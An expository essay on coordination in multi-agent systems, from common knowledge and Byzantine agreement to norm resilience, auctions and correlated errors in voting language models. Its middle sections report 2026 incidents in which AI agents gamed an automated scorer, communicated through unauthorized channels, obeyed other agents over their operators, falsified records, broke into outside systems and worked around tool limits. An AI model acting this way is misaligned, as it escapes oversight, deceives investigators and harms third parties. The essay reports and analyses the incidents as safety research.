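Part of the loss occurs because agents fail to coordinate their actions, not because they lack information. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) tested teams in which one agent commanded all the others using only its own observations, and they often did about as well as teams with full information sharing. This result favours central command even when the controller knows little, although the two-alarm game shows that it doesn't always work.

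### Orders that everyone must carry out at once

Unreliable messages cause a different kind of loss. In the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray described in 1978, two generals are camped on opposite hills. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have not yet agreed on a plan and can communicate only through a messenger, who may be captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

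General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. But B knows that A won't attack without the confirmation, and B can't tell whether A received it, so A has to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

Halpern and Moses (1990) prove in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that no number of messages is enough for two generals to coordinate an attack if messages can get lost. Suppose a procedure works with a certain number of delivered messages, and no procedure works with fewer. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals never attack separately, the other general must attack even if the message gets lost. The procedure therefore works with one fewer message, which contradicts the assumption.

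The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is **common knowledge** in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses show that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, but each delivered message adds at most one level of "everyone knows". If messages can fail, sending them can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without them, even on a night when every message gets through. Dropping the requirement that the generals attack simultaneously doesn't help, because no procedure can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other eventually will.

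A controller may need 100 servers to switch to a new encryption key at the same moment, because any server that switches alone loses contact with the rest. Over an unreliable network, the controller can confirm that every server has received the order, but it can't guarantee to each server that all the others will act on it. If the servers are programmed to wait for that guarantee, they will never switch.

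In practice, designers can avoid the problem by relaxing one of its assumptions:

- **Accept a small risk.** General A can send six messengers and attack regardless, while B attacks if any of them arrives. If each has a 10% chance of capture, independently of the others, A attacks alone one time in a million. One patrol that catches all six would make the risk far higher.
- **Use reliable messages and a shared clock.** If every message arrives within a known time, an order sent early enough to "switch at 02:00" can become common knowledge before the deadline.
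- **Allow some overlap.** The servers can accept both keys for an hour, so that they don't have to switch together. Halpern and Moses note that distributed databases tolerate a similar short period in which different sites have different records.
- **Agree beforehand.** If both generals leave headquarters with orders to attack at dawn on Tuesday, they don't need a messenger.

Advance agreement works because whatever a designer builds into every agent can be common knowledge from the start. The designer can therefore give the agents a certainty that commands sent over an unreliable link can't.

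### Deals that need communication

Agents with different goals may also be unable to make deals without exchanging messages. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) describes a procedure in which each agent announces, at the same time, both the outcomes it would accept and the action it will take if there is no deal. If the agents' lists of acceptable outcomes overlap, a fair arbiter picks one from the overlap, and each agent must do its part.

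In the prisoner's dilemma between the two companies' backup servers, server A offers two outcomes: its best outcome, in which only A runs fast, and the one in which both run slowly. Server B makes the corresponding offer. The only outcome on both lists is that both run slowly, so each gets 3 instead of 1.

The procedure also works when there are several equally good plans. If exactly one of two servers should restart, each can offer both plans and let the arbiter choose. Rosenschein and Genesereth conclude that agents cannot coordinate some mutually beneficial activity without communication. However, they count even identifying oneself as communication, and that is all agents need to do if they share a rule for who goes first.

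For the backups, the servers need an enforceable agreement as well as a way to exchange messages. If server A could promise to run slowly and then run fast, it would get 5, so B would have no reason to rely on the promise.

Agents also need to understand each other. Allen, Goldman and Zilberstein show in *Learning to Communicate in Decentralized Systems* that free messages remove the coordination problem for agents with a shared goal if the agents can describe everything they observe and intend to do, their combined observations reveal the state, and they speak the same language.

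### Acting on old instructions or waiting

An agent that loses contact with its controller has to decide whether to act on its last instructions or wait for new ones. Let *p* be the probability that the old instructions are still right. If they are, waiting costs *W* in delay. If they are out of date, acting costs *H* in harm. Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*H* is less than *pW*, or equivalently when

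*p* > *H*/(*H* + *W*).

Suppose a server's last instruction was to delete an old backup. Keeping the backup for another day costs $10, but deleting it by mistake would cost $10,000. The server should delete it only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the instruction still applies. Now suppose the instruction was to block an attack that would do $9,000 of damage, and that a needless block would cost $1,000. The server then needs to be only 10% sure.

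A longer silence can favour either acting or waiting, because delay becomes more harmful while the old instructions become less likely to be right. The reason for the silence matters too. If an attack on the company may have taken the controller offline, the instructions it gave that morning are a worse guide than they would be after a routine network fault.

Acting without messages suits tasks where delay does harm, mistakes are easy to undo, and each agent's work is separate. CFEngine's repairs, which are safe to repeat, are a good example. Waiting is better when an action is hard to reverse or fails unless every agent takes it together. But waiting isn't always safe. A circling drone uses up fuel, and a server that holds a shared file while it waits can stop everyone else's work.

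A team needs its members to make the same choice. Two robots that lose contact while carrying a table may drop it if one walks on and the other stops. Their designer can give both the same rule to follow when they lose contact, but the rule may fail if only one notices that the link is down.

Sometimes the best choice is to try to restore contact. In Al-Husseini and colleagues' model, a plan can send an agent somewhere partly because the agent will be able to communicate there. But as Bernstein and colleagues point out, two robots pushing a box may lose time by stopping to talk. In *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025), agents searching for fires in a simulation estimate how much worse their plan may be than one based on everyone's information. An agent could use this estimate to communicate only when the gap outweighs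 the time it would take.

An agent that keeps acting after it loses contact cannot be ordered to stop. A controller can limit this risk by giving permission that expires, for example after an hour. If their clocks agree and the agent complies, the agent will have stopped after an hour of silence, and the controller can safely give the job to another.

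## Systems whose agents may not comply

A permission that expires after an hour protects a system only if the agent stops when the hour is up. If the agent might not stop, the controller needs another safeguard, and the right one depends on why the agent might not follow instructions.

### Five reasons why a command fails

If the controller orders server 12 to close port 23 and the port is still open an hour later, at least five things could have gone wrong.

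| Cause | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The command didn't reach the agent | A network fault dropped it | Resend it until the server confirms, or agree in advance what the server does when it hears nothing |
| The agent couldn't act | The disk is full, so the server can't save the new setting | Have the server report the problem, then fix it or use another server |
| The agent misread the command | The server closed the port on only one of its two network connections | Name the result, and check the result as well as the reply |
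| The agent declined | Its owner needs a program that uses the port | Negotiate, or make it worthwhile to agree |
| The agent is hostile or compromised | An attacker controls the server and wants the port open | Cut it off, withdraw its credentials and distrust its reports |

A controller that sees only that a port is still open can't tell whether the server missed the order to close it, couldn't carry it out, refused, or was compromised. The wrong remedy wastes time or does harm. A fine doesn't free space on a full disk, and repeating an order to a compromised server reveals to the attacker what the company is worried about. It makes sense to begin with easy checks. A confirmation shows that the order arrived, an error report may show what prevented the action, and a scan of the port from another machine shows whether the server's reply is true. Even then, an agent that refuses may claim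 that it can't act, as employees sometimes do.

### Preventing violations or punishing them

A norm is a rule for how agents in a system should behave, which the agents may be able to break. Designers can uphold a norm by regimentation, which makes violations impossible, or by enforcement, which leaves violations possible but detects and penalises them. For example, if a company wants each server to use at most 10 gigabytes of shared storage, it can set the storage system to reject data beyond that limit, or it can let servers exceed the limit and charge their owners for the excess.

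Governments work under some constraints they cannot break and others they may be able to break. A government can change the law only through its own legislative procedure, because a text that skips the procedure doesn't become law. It should also respect human rights treaties, but it may be able to pass a law that violates one and face punishment later. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016) describes lawmakers as strongly constrained in how they can change the rules and only loosely constrained in what the rules should contain.

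Enforcement works on a rational agent if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the rule, that is, if *pF* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain. If going over the storage limit is worth $10 to a server's owner and the fine is $50, the company has to catch more than one violation in five.

*Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) points out that violations can be hard to detect and penalties hard to impose in large networks, for example across national borders. A penalty also comes too late if the violation was deleting the only backup, and it has no effect on an agent with nothing to lose.

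Regimentation works regardless of what the agent wants, but the designer has to foresee the forbidden act and be able to block it. Supervisory control theory showed that some rules can't be enforced this way, because a supervisor can't prevent events such as breakdowns. A strict barrier also blocks reasonable exceptions. For example, a server limited to ten gigabytes can't get an eleventh for an emergency backup.

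The storage limit controls the server's surroundings and leaves its policy unchanged, so the server may go on trying to write more data. If the company removed the code that writes to shared storage, it would be changing the agent itself, which is a form of design-time control. With a language-model agent, whether a control changes the agent or its surroundings depends on what counts as part of the agent. A check in the harness around the model changes what the whole agent does, but the model may keep proposing the forbidden action.

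An agent blocked by a limit still has a reason to look for another route if its goal hasn't changed. For example, a capable language-model agent that reaches a storage limit may look for somewhere else to put the data, whereas an ordinary server will keep running into the limit in the same way.

### How many agents can break a rule

Ågotnes and his colleagues start from the assumption that some agents will break the rules, and ask whether the rules still achieve their purpose. They represent the system as a graph in which each point is a state and each arrow is a move that one agent can make. A norm forbids some of the arrows, but it must leave at least one permitted arrow out of every state. To find out whether the norm works when only certain agents comply:

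1. Write down the objective, such as "every agent always gets another turn eventually".
2. Delete the forbidden arrows that belong to the agents who comply.
3. Leave everyone else's arrows in place.
4. Check whether the objective holds on every path through the remaining graph.

A group of agents is *sufficient* if the objective holds whenever all its members comply, whatever the others do. A group is *necessary* if the objective holds only if all its members comply. The norm's *resilience* is the largest number of agents that can defect, whichever ones they are, without causing the objective to fail.

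In one of the paper's examples, four agents share three PCs. They act in turn, and each needs one PC from time to time. The norm requires an agent with a PC to give it up on its next turn. The objective is that, at any point, every agent will eventually get a PC again.

If two agents defect, they can keep two of the PCs forever, but the other two agents can take turns with the third, so everyone still gets a PC. If three agents defect, they can keep all three PCs, and the fourth agent never gets one. The resilience is therefore 2. Compliance by any two agents is sufficient, and no particular agent's compliance is necessary.

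By the same reasoning, if there are more agents than PCs, a group sharing *m* PCs can tolerate *m* − 1 defectors, however large the group is. For example, 100 agents sharing three PCs could tolerate only two defectors. The designer can raise the resilience by buying more PCs, and if there is one for each agent, the norm is unnecessary.

The system can tolerate two agents breaking the first rule only because of a second rule, that nobody may hold two PCs at once. Ågotnes and colleagues regiment this second rule, building it into the system for every agent, before they ask who complies with the first. Without it, a single defector could take all three PCs and lock everyone else out, so the resilience would be 0.

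Counting defectors isn't enough when agents have different needs. In another version there are one printer, two scanners and three PCs:

- Agent *a* needs the printer and a PC.
- Agent *b* needs the printer and a scanner.
- Agent *c* needs a scanner and a PC.
- Agent *d* needs a scanner.

The norm is that an agent with everything it needs must release it all on its next turn. If *a* defects, it can keep the printer from *b* forever, and *b* can do the same to *a*, so both are necessary. They aren't sufficient, because *c* and *d* could keep both scanners, leaving *b* without one. But *a* and *b* with either *c* or *d* are sufficient. The resilience is 0, even though the system still works if only *c* or only *d* defects. A designer who can afford only one reliable agent should not spend the money on *d*.

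Some safety conditions are too complicated to state as a list or a number. For example, a boiler may be safe as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. Ågotnes and his colleagues provide a logical notation that can describe any pattern of compliance a system needs.

How hard it is to compute the answer depends on the objective. If the objective must be met whatever path the system takes, extra compliance can't hurt. A computer can then quickly test whether a group is sufficient by checking only the worst case, in which nobody outside the group complies. Finding the resilience takes more work because there are many possible groups of defectors. Among 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs but about 17 trillion groups of ten.

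If the objective is that something must remain possible, it can fail because more agents comply. For example, testers might want to be able to reach an error screen that appears only if some agent breaks the rule. Checking such an objective may require trying every combination of compliant and defecting agents outside the group of reliable agents, and no known method is fast in every case. Designing a norm that a given reliable group can uphold is even harder.

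The method is useful because the designer doesn't have to know why an agent will break the rule. A PC that an agent never returns is out of use whether the agent crashed or wanted to keep it. But the model leaves out deception. Every agent in it acts on the real state of the system, and a defector can't tell one agent that a PC is free and another that it is taken.

### When some agents may lie

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), asked how honest agents can agree on an order when other agents may lie about it. In their story, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who can then compare notes by messenger. Anyone may be a traitor, including the commander. Every message arrives, and the receiver knows who sent it, so the generals don't have the problem of captured messengers. A solution has to meet two conditions:

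- All loyal lieutenants carry out the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, all loyal lieutenants carry out the order he sent.

No method can meet both conditions for three generals if one of them may be a traitor and the messages are unsigned. Lecture notes from Imperial College London explain this with two situations that one lieutenant can't tell apart. With the other lieutenant's side added, the argument is:

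1. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the commander is loyal.
2. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports the order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received exactly the same messages as before, so he attacks.
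3. Lieutenant 2 has heard "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from Lieutenant 1. He would have heard the same from a loyal commander and a lying Lieutenant 1, and then he would have had to retreat. So he retreats.
4. The treacherous commander has therefore made one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat, which violates the first condition.

Further discussion between the lieutenants doesn't help. A traitor can go on sending whatever an honest general would have sent in the other situation.

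Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant hears the true order twice, once from the commander and once from the other loyal lieutenant. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on their orders truthfully, so they all have the same three orders and reach the same decision.

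In general, *n* generals can cope with *f* traitors using unsigned messages only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

The limit for larger groups follows from the three-general argument. If six generals could cope with two traitors, three generals could cope with one by each playing the parts of two, which the argument rules out. A group of 100 servers can therefore tolerate 33 liars, but would need three more servers to tolerate 34. In a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport credits Shostak with the original method for four processors and Pease with extending it to larger numbers.

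Lamport and colleagues show that if orders carry signatures nobody can forge, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. A lying lieutenant can't invent an order to retreat, so he can only pass on the order he received or keep quiet. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants find out when they compare them, and they can both follow a rule such as "retreat if the orders conflict".

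Signatures work only while the keys are secret. An attacker who takes over a server may also get its key, and can then sign anything in its name. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that an order is good. If a treacherous commander sends every lieutenant the same disastrous order, the loyal ones will meet both conditions by carrying it out.

### Making it worthwhile to obey

A designer can also rely on an agent to follow commands if obeying is in the agent's own interest. Ågotnes and his colleagues find this approach attractive where it is possible. But a designer can't always find incentives that achieve a given objective, and some agents in a large open system will probably act irrationally anyway.

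Suppose a company needs an archive compressed and tells three servers with different owners to report their true costs. Server A's cost is $10, B's is $14 and C's is $20. The company gives the job to the server that reports the lowest cost, but pays it the second-lowest reported cost. If all three report honestly, A gets the job and is paid $14, for a profit of $4.

No server can gain by lying on its own. A would still get $14 if it bid $13, and it would lose the job if it bid more than $14. B could win only by bidding less than $10, and it would then receive $10 for work that costs it $14. Each server's bid affects whether it wins but not what the company pays it, so its best bid is its true cost, whatever the others do. The economist William Vickrey analysed auctions of this kind in 1961.

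The rule fails if two of the servers work together. A and B can agree that B will bid $30. The second-lowest bid is now C's $20, so A gets $20 and makes a profit of $10. If A passes $3 of this to B, A has $7 instead of $4 and B has $3 instead of nothing. The company pays $6 more for the same work.

The company can stop the servers from communicating. It can also ban secret payments, but then it has to detect them, so it again relies on enforcement.

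Language-model agents get their incentives mainly from training, which rewards some results and makes the behaviour that produced them more common. A grader that checks only the result also rewards any rule-breaking that helped produce it. Several incidents in 2026 suggest that this happens in practice and that keeping agents apart is difficult.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models in an evaluation where each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, seemingly mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could pass tasks they hadn't been able to solve. The figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a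 report by METR, an independent evaluator. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to study, but they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI gave these agents no tool for talking to one another, but they shared a service where they could all leave messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), unauthorized communication often began when an agent left a note in an outside system, usually as a memory aid, and other agents found it. OpenAI believes that this unplanned coordination through traces spread from training in which agents were allowed to work together. Its engineers wiped the messages in early July when they rebuilt the service after an outage, but the agents had a new message board within days. Agents may be communicating even if nobody connected them, so operators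 have to keep checking.

The agents broke OpenAI's limits, but for many of them the problem was less that they wouldn't obey than that they obeyed other agents. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Another agent had stopped because it thought an action was unauthorized, but it went ahead when a different agent posted a "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to join, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

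METR also found that some agents took risks with their own tasks to get information for the group, so scoring each agent separately didn't give them enough reason to work separately. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified records, always on a small scale, which would have misled an investigator who treated the transcripts as honest reports.

OpenAI names four patterns of misaligned behaviour behind the incident: cheating to get a higher score, persisting on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorization, and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Ågotnes and his colleagues require every norm to leave the agents a permitted move. Here that move was to give up, but the agents had little reason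 to choose it. OpenAI is now training models to recognize a broken task and ask for help or stop, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

The evaluation also ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In later tests, ChatGPT's production instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff had noticed some of the unauthorized messages and internet access as early as late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this activity was.

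### Smaller violations at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that should have required permission or payment, and got around limits on their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier.

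Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. When a model couldn't finish a task in the expected way, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. But the cases don't all have the same cause:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page, so it seems to have misjudged the situation rather than rejected the instruction.
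- An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.
- In a separate run, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while it was producing sample tasks for web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but said nothing about submitting forms.

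In the last case the model broke no explicit rule, so perfect compliance wouldn't have prevented the false tip. The police department's filter limited the damage by marking the message as spam. The model sent the tip on 18 July, but Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, and enforcement is a weak deterrent when detection takes that long.

Anthropic had already found that it was relying too much on isolation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found that they tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a task. *Improving our alignment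 and security efforts* acknowledges that the company had depended largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that layer failed, the next defence was the models' own judgment, which the false briefing had made worse.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as those four. This suggests that severe cases were rare, but it doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance. Most of the models in those transcripts may never have had an open connection. Anthropic's first, smaller search had also missed one of the four cases.

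Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is also repairing or removing training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions. In tests, its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases, though tools built after those incidents would be expected to stop them. Anthropic says that alignment training alone may not be enough.

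### A fault or the normal condition

Defenders of central command see incidents like these as faults to reduce. OpenAI says its own "should never have occurred", and much of the evidence supports this view. The agents' discussions centred on a small set of unsolvable tasks, and ordinary safeguards could greatly reduce the attacks in later tests. If most violations come from a few identifiable causes, engineers can remove those causes and keep giving commands.

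Promise theorists regard non-compliance as normal. In their view, a command doesn't guarantee compliance, and designers should establish in advance which instructions each agent will accept and from whom. Doing this would have been useful for agents that took orders from a message board.

In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) argues that an agent has to consent to a role before the norms of that role can bind it, and that agents in complex settings have to govern one another because no inflexible set of constraints is effective there. Singh also discusses a difficulty that the political theorist Hanna Pitkin found in John Locke's account of consent. If merely living in a country counts as tacit consent to its laws, then people who consent and people who don't are governed in the same way, and consent explains nothing. The same difficulty arises in promise theory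 when a valve counts as having accepted every current that opens it. Singh does not rely on consent alone, and expects a system to have technical controls that limit the harm from malfunction or misconduct.

No incident can refute promise theory's axiom, but evidence could show whether designers do better to treat violations as faults or to plan for them permanently. It would help to measure how often new models break rules in situations their developers didn't train or test them for. If that rate keeps falling towards zero, it makes sense to treat violations as faults. If it levels off, or if models find a new kind of violation whenever developers fix an old one, designers should plan for violations permanently.

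The number of commands matters as well as the compliance rate. If an agent carried out 99.99% of its commands, matching GPT-6 Astra's score in OpenAI's override tests, a company that sent it ten commands a day would see a failure about once in three years and could reasonably investigate each one as a fault. A company that sent a million a day would see about 100 failures daily. It could still work to reduce them, but it would need a system that works despite them.

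Researchers could test this directly by building the same system twice, once with commands that the designers expect agents to obey and once with explicit acceptances and a plan for every refusal. They could then cause each of the five kinds of failure at several rates and compare the damage with the resources each design needs to run. If the second design does better only when failures are common, the choice depends on how reliable the agents are.

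## Which design fails less often

Even an agent that obeys every command can miss one because it is offline, but both designs can cope with that. They differ more when the controller breaks down or gives a bad order, or when many agents make the same mistake.

### Reaching a hundred servers

Suppose each of the company's 100 servers is reachable 99% of the time, independently of the others. If the controller pushes a new setting once, the setting reaches all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In the other 63% or so of pushes, at least one server keeps its old setting.

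In the pull design, a server that can't fetch the file tries again later. If it makes three attempts and they fail independently, all three fail once in a million rounds. With 100 servers, at least one misses the update about once in 10,000 rounds.

But only the servers can retry in that comparison. A controller that tries each server up to three times does equally well, as long as it records which ones have confirmed. Retries also help less when a fault lasts, since a server that is off all weekend misses every attempt made on Saturday. The pull design has a small advantage here, because the server can fetch the file as soon as it starts up, whereas the controller first has to detect that the server is back.

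### When the controller is down or wrong

A controller that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. During those hours it can't push repairs, but servers that pull their configuration keep repairing themselves. Neither design can deliver new changes during the outage, so an urgent security fix has to wait.

Local execution gives much less protection against a controller that is wrong. A bad command can reach all 100 servers within seconds, and reliable retrying does harm here because it ensures that the mistake reaches every server. If servers instead pull a bad file at random times over an hour and an engineer withdraws it after six minutes, only about ten will have taken it. A controller that pushes commands could also limit the damage by sending them to ten servers first and waiting.

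Recovery from a mistake depends on what it breaks. If it blocks incoming connections, a push controller can't connect to the servers to correct it, but pull servers can still fetch a new file. If it breaks the fetching program, pull servers can't fetch the correction, but a push controller could still send it.

Teams of language-model agents also suffer when the central agent is wrong. *DynaHMRC* (2026) describes a robot team whose central planner misjudged the team's progress, which left every robot idle and delayed the search for a missing object. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), errors spread faster through teams that communicated through a hub than through decentralized ones. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) examined failures in four kinds of task and concluded that the orchestrator was the bottleneck. That doesn't show that the teams would do better without one, since the orchestrator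 also has the hardest job.

### Six ways to manage a network

In *Scalability of Peer Configuration Management in Partially Reliable and Ad Hoc Networks* (2003), Burgess and Canright compared six designs, from central control to free exchange between machines, and worked out how large a network each could manage. In their analysis, each machine develops configuration errors at an average rate *E* and receives repairs at a rate *R*. If *R* is below *E*, errors pile up without end, and the design has failed. The analysis assumes that machines become unavailable independently and considers only long-run averages.

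In the first model, one controller repairs every machine over perfect links. If it can make *C* repairs an hour, each of the *N* machines gets *C*/*N* of them. The design fails when this is less than *E*, the number of errors each machine develops an hour, which happens once *N* exceeds *C*/*E*. For example, a controller that can make 1,000 repairs an hour can look after 500 machines that each develop two errors an hour.

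The limit stays the same when the second model adds unreliable links. Fewer machines are reachable at any moment, but each gets a larger share of the controller's capacity, and the two effects cancel. This holds only if finding the reachable machines takes none of the controller's time or capacity. The average also leaves out any harm that a badly configured machine does while it waits for the controller.

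The third model is the pull design, in which each machine repairs itself according to a central policy. Repair capacity grows with the network, and the controller sends only updates, which are much rarer than repairs. If machines also pass the updates on to one another, the design can in principle work at any size. Mobile devices with short-range radios are an exception, because their messages need more hops as the network grows, which again limits its size, though the limit is much higher.

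The other three models give the machines more freedom:

- In the fourth, each machine can reject parts of the policy. CFEngine worked this way, and in 2003 the largest groups of machines sharing one policy had about 10,000 members.
- In the fifth, sub-controllers edit the policy for local groups. Ten sub-controllers can distribute ten times as many updates as one controller.
- In the sixth, there is no centre, and machines swap policies with one another. This has no size limit in principle, but Burgess and Canright leave open whether it would find better policies than a central author. They warn that it could become unstable and that relying on peers invites malicious activity.

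The third and fourth models scale identically, even though only the machines in the fourth use their freedom to refuse. The gain in scale therefore comes from moving the repair work onto the machines, and the power to refuse adds nothing to it. Refusal might help when the policy is bad, but the analysis doesn't cover that case.

### Votes and common causes

A system can also protect itself by giving several agents the same job. Suppose three agents check a new settings file, each errs 5% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

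3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

Now suppose that a fifth of each agent's errors has a common cause, such as a misleading sentence in the instructions they all read. All three then err together 1% of the time. Their remaining errors, 4% each, produce a wrong majority another 0.5% of the time, so the majority is wrong about 1.5% of the time, twice as often as before.

Adding agents barely helps when they share a cause of error. A vote among five agents with independent errors would be wrong about 0.1% of the time. If a common cause also makes them all wrong 1% of the time, the vote is wrong about 1.1% of the time, and no number of agents gets that below 1%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses a similar model for language-model agents and also accounts for the program that counts the votes. A vote among agents that nobody commands can still have a single point of failure, because if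 that program fails 2% of the time, the system fails at least that often, however many agents vote.

These agents exchange no messages, so one agent's mistake does not cause another's. But redundancy also requires their mistakes to be statistically independent, because a second agent adds little if it is wrong in the same cases as the first.

The loss can be expressed as an effective number of agents. If *N* agents' votes have a pairwise correlation of ρ, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the number of independent agents they are worth as

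*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

When the pairwise correlation ρ between agents' failures is 0.2, five agents are worth 2.8 independent ones, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no group is worth more than 5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of language models that judge other models' work. The formula is only a guide. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that two groups with the same pairwise correlation can differ in how often most of their members fail at once, which determines how often a majority vote fails.

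### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority of the outputs. The method's promised reliability depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

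Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

Of the 27 versions, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 if they had failed independently at these rates. In two tests, eight versions failed at once.

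Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. They also stress that their result comes from a single application, and that voting is still useful, though less reliable than the theory predicts.

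Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Unlike Knight and Leveson, they traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

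Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, across all 17,296 possible groups. But if programs with these failure rates had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once. About 68% of the groups never failed, while the rest averaged roughly 416 failures each, more than the average single program. The overall average therefore doesn't predict whether a particular group will fail.

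### Language models that are wrong together

Evidence suggests that different language models, like students who took similar courses, tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually accurate. A panel made up of the most accurate models may therefore be especially likely to share errors.

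*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a vote. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because the vote also gives weak models the same weight as strong ones.

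Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula above, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation between people's errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5. Some correlation is unavoidable for both people and models, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

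Mixing models helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) evaluated 12 models on 224 programming problems in five languages. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), combining models made failures less correlated, but reliability improved by less than half as much as it would if failures were independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the language or prompt.

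Voting works best when agents that err give different answers. If a calculation has one right result and thousands of possible wrong ones, the right result can win even when most agents miss it. This can't happen with a yes-or-no decision about whether to apply a file, because every agent that errs gives the same answer.

### Teams with and without an orchestrator

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralized teams, an orchestrator divided the work and checked the results. In decentralized teams, agents debated each other, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some direct contact between agents. Each team had the same total text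 budget as the single agent, so each member could do less thinking.

On average, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, decentralized teams 47.7%, centralized teams 46.3%, hybrid teams 45.2% and independent teams 37.0%. The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

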